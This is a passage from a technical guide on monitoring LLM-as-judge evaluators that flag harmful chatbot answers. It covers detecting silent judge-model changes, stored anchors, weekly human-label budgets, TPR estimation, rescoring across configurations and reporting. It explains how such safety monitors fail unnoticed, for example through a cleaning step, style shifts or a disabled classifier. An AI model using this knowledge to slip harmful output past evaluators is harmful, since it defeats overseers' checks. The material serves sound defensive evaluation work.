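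It is cheaper to monitor the judge's model with the hourly "x" test by Chauvin and colleagues as a first warning, and re-score the anchors when the test detects a jump. The test costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the reselling service OpenRouter return the probabilities it requires. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method for the other endpoints, which is to search for prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model alters which one appears. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint, which avoids searching for new prompts after each change.

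After a judge alarm, a team can use about 200 judge calls on anchors to choose among Zhang and Yang's remedies for a new judge. They recommend rejecting the judge for the task if more than half of the items receive the same score, and rescoring the old items if the ranking has changed by more than the judge's usual noise. If neither condition holds but more than 10% of items cross the pass mark, they recommend converting the scores.

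### What stored anchors cannot reveal

Anchors stored as rendered inputs skip the cleaning step. If the company in the opening case had stored its anchors this way, they would have kept their links after the engineer added the new step. The judge would have scored them as before, so the evaluator would have looked fine on the anchors while it missed 30% of harmful answers in live traffic.

Raw anchors would have revealed the loss, as long as some of them contained links. But they are still answers from last spring, so their scores won't change if the chatbot starts to write in a narrative style that the judge handles badly.

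| Change | Input checks | Rendered anchors | Raw anchors | Fresh human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider replaces the judge's model | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New cleaning step | Often | No | Yes, if they contain affected text | Yes, if people read the raw text |
| New style or subject in the answers | Often | No | No | Yes |
| Stricter definition of harm | No | No | No | Yes, under the new definition |

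"Yes" means the method can reveal the change if the effect and the sample are large enough. Storing both copies of each anchor takes little space and helps to locate a fault. If the scores change for the raw copies but not for the rendered copies, the fault is in the cleaning step or the template. If they change for both, the fault is in the model, its settings or the parser.

The third row also shows a weakness in Li's rule. If an unchanged judge starts to make more mistakes because the answers have a new style, the anchors show no change and the rule attributes any shift in scores to the product, which is different but may not be worse.

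### How many fresh labels a team can afford

The evaluator's errors on current answers can be measured only if people label some of those answers. Most of the labels have to go to unflagged answers, because that is where the missed harmful ones are. In the spring configuration, 86.5% of answers are unflagged, and the harmful share of these is about 1.2%. If the TPR falls to 0.70, that share rises to about 3.4%.

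Suppose people label 75 random unflagged answers and 25 random flagged ones each week. At two minutes per answer, this takes one person a little over three hours. Over four weeks, the team should expect to find three or four harmful answers among the 300 unflagged ones if nothing has changed. It could investigate whenever it finds eight or more. This threshold would cause a false alarm in about one in 40 four-week periods, and would detect the fall to 0.70 within four weeks about 80% of the time.

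The 100 flagged answers show whether the TPR fell or harm became more common. After the drop, the evaluator flags 11.5% of answers, and about 61% of these are harmful, so it catches harmful answers amounting to 7% of all answers. If 10 of the 300 unflagged answers are harmful, it misses harmful answers amounting to about another 3% of all answers. The estimated TPR is 7 / (7 + 3) = 0.70, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.57 to 0.81. The estimate is imprecise, but the interval clearly excludes the spring figure of 0.90.

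With the same budget, the team can't detect small losses quickly. To notice a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 equally reliably, it would need about 3,200 unflagged answers, which would take most of a year. Checks that take little effort therefore remain useful, since they can prompt the team to label more answers when something looks unusual.

Labeling random samples also doesn't work for very rare harms. If 0.1% of answers are harmful and the evaluator catches 90% of them, only about one unflagged answer in 10,000 is harmful. The team then has to rely on user reports, red-teaming and known harmful texts sent through the live pipeline. The commentary on Anthropic's report recommends such planted texts to confirm that a filter is running. Had the team sent them daily, it would have discovered the switched-off classifier within a day. Planted texts are little help in detecting kinds of harm that nobody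 thought to include.

Labellers' standards can drift too. To check for this, a team can mix a few old anchors, unmarked, into each week's queue. If people now label these differently from before, their standard has changed, and the evaluator may not have changed. Li recommends periodically replacing the oldest anchors with newly labelled items so that the set keeps up with current standards.

### Comparing results with earlier ones

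After a configuration change, old and new scores no longer belong on the same line of a chart. In the opening case, the flagged share fell from 13.5% to 11.5% although the harm rate stayed at 10%, so an average for the whole year would describe neither period. Corrected harm rates can still be compared if the company measured each configuration's error rates on the kind of input that configuration receives, because the corrected rates estimate the same quantity.

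For other scores, the company can run the new configuration on a sample of stored outputs from before the change. Suppose the old outputs score 4.2 under the old judge and 3.9 under the new one. If this month's outputs also score 3.9 under the new judge, the drop from 4.2 is not evidence that quality has fallen. If the company deleted the old outputs for privacy, it can't make this comparison and should start a new trend line, marking where the configuration changed.

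Rescoring the old outputs is safer than applying a fixed conversion to their scores. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Gemma scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than the older Gemma did, so adding a constant to every score would make one group's scores worse. For both Gemma and Qwen, even a conversion fitted to all the proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual scores changed.

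Readers can make these comparisons only if the configuration appears next to each published number. Yang and colleagues ask for the number of valid and readable verdicts, the rule for handling unreadable ones, and the results of swapping the answers and adding padding. They also want raw replies stored when a pipeline combines several verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) states that its tests ran from March to April 2026 and presents its results as a snapshot because providers may update their models without notice.

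*Legal Research Bench* (2026) compares its judge, GPT-5.4, with three attorneys on 341 scoring decisions and reports 5.6% false positives and 7.0% false negatives. These are probably percentages of all decisions. If they were percentages of the items the attorneys failed and passed, respectively, the judge would agree with the attorneys more often than the paper reports. To correct the benchmark's scores, a reader would therefore also need the share of items that the attorneys passed.

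For the company in the opening case, a complete entry could fit in three lines:

> The estimated harm rate in October was 10% (95% interval 4% to 16%), and the evaluator flagged 11.5% of answers. Evaluator configuration 14 has been in use since 3 July, with cleaning code 3.2, prompt 7, [judge model and date of access] and a threshold of 0.5. Its TPR was 0.70 and its FPR was 0.05, measured in October on 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers. We left out the 0.4% of replies that were unreadable.
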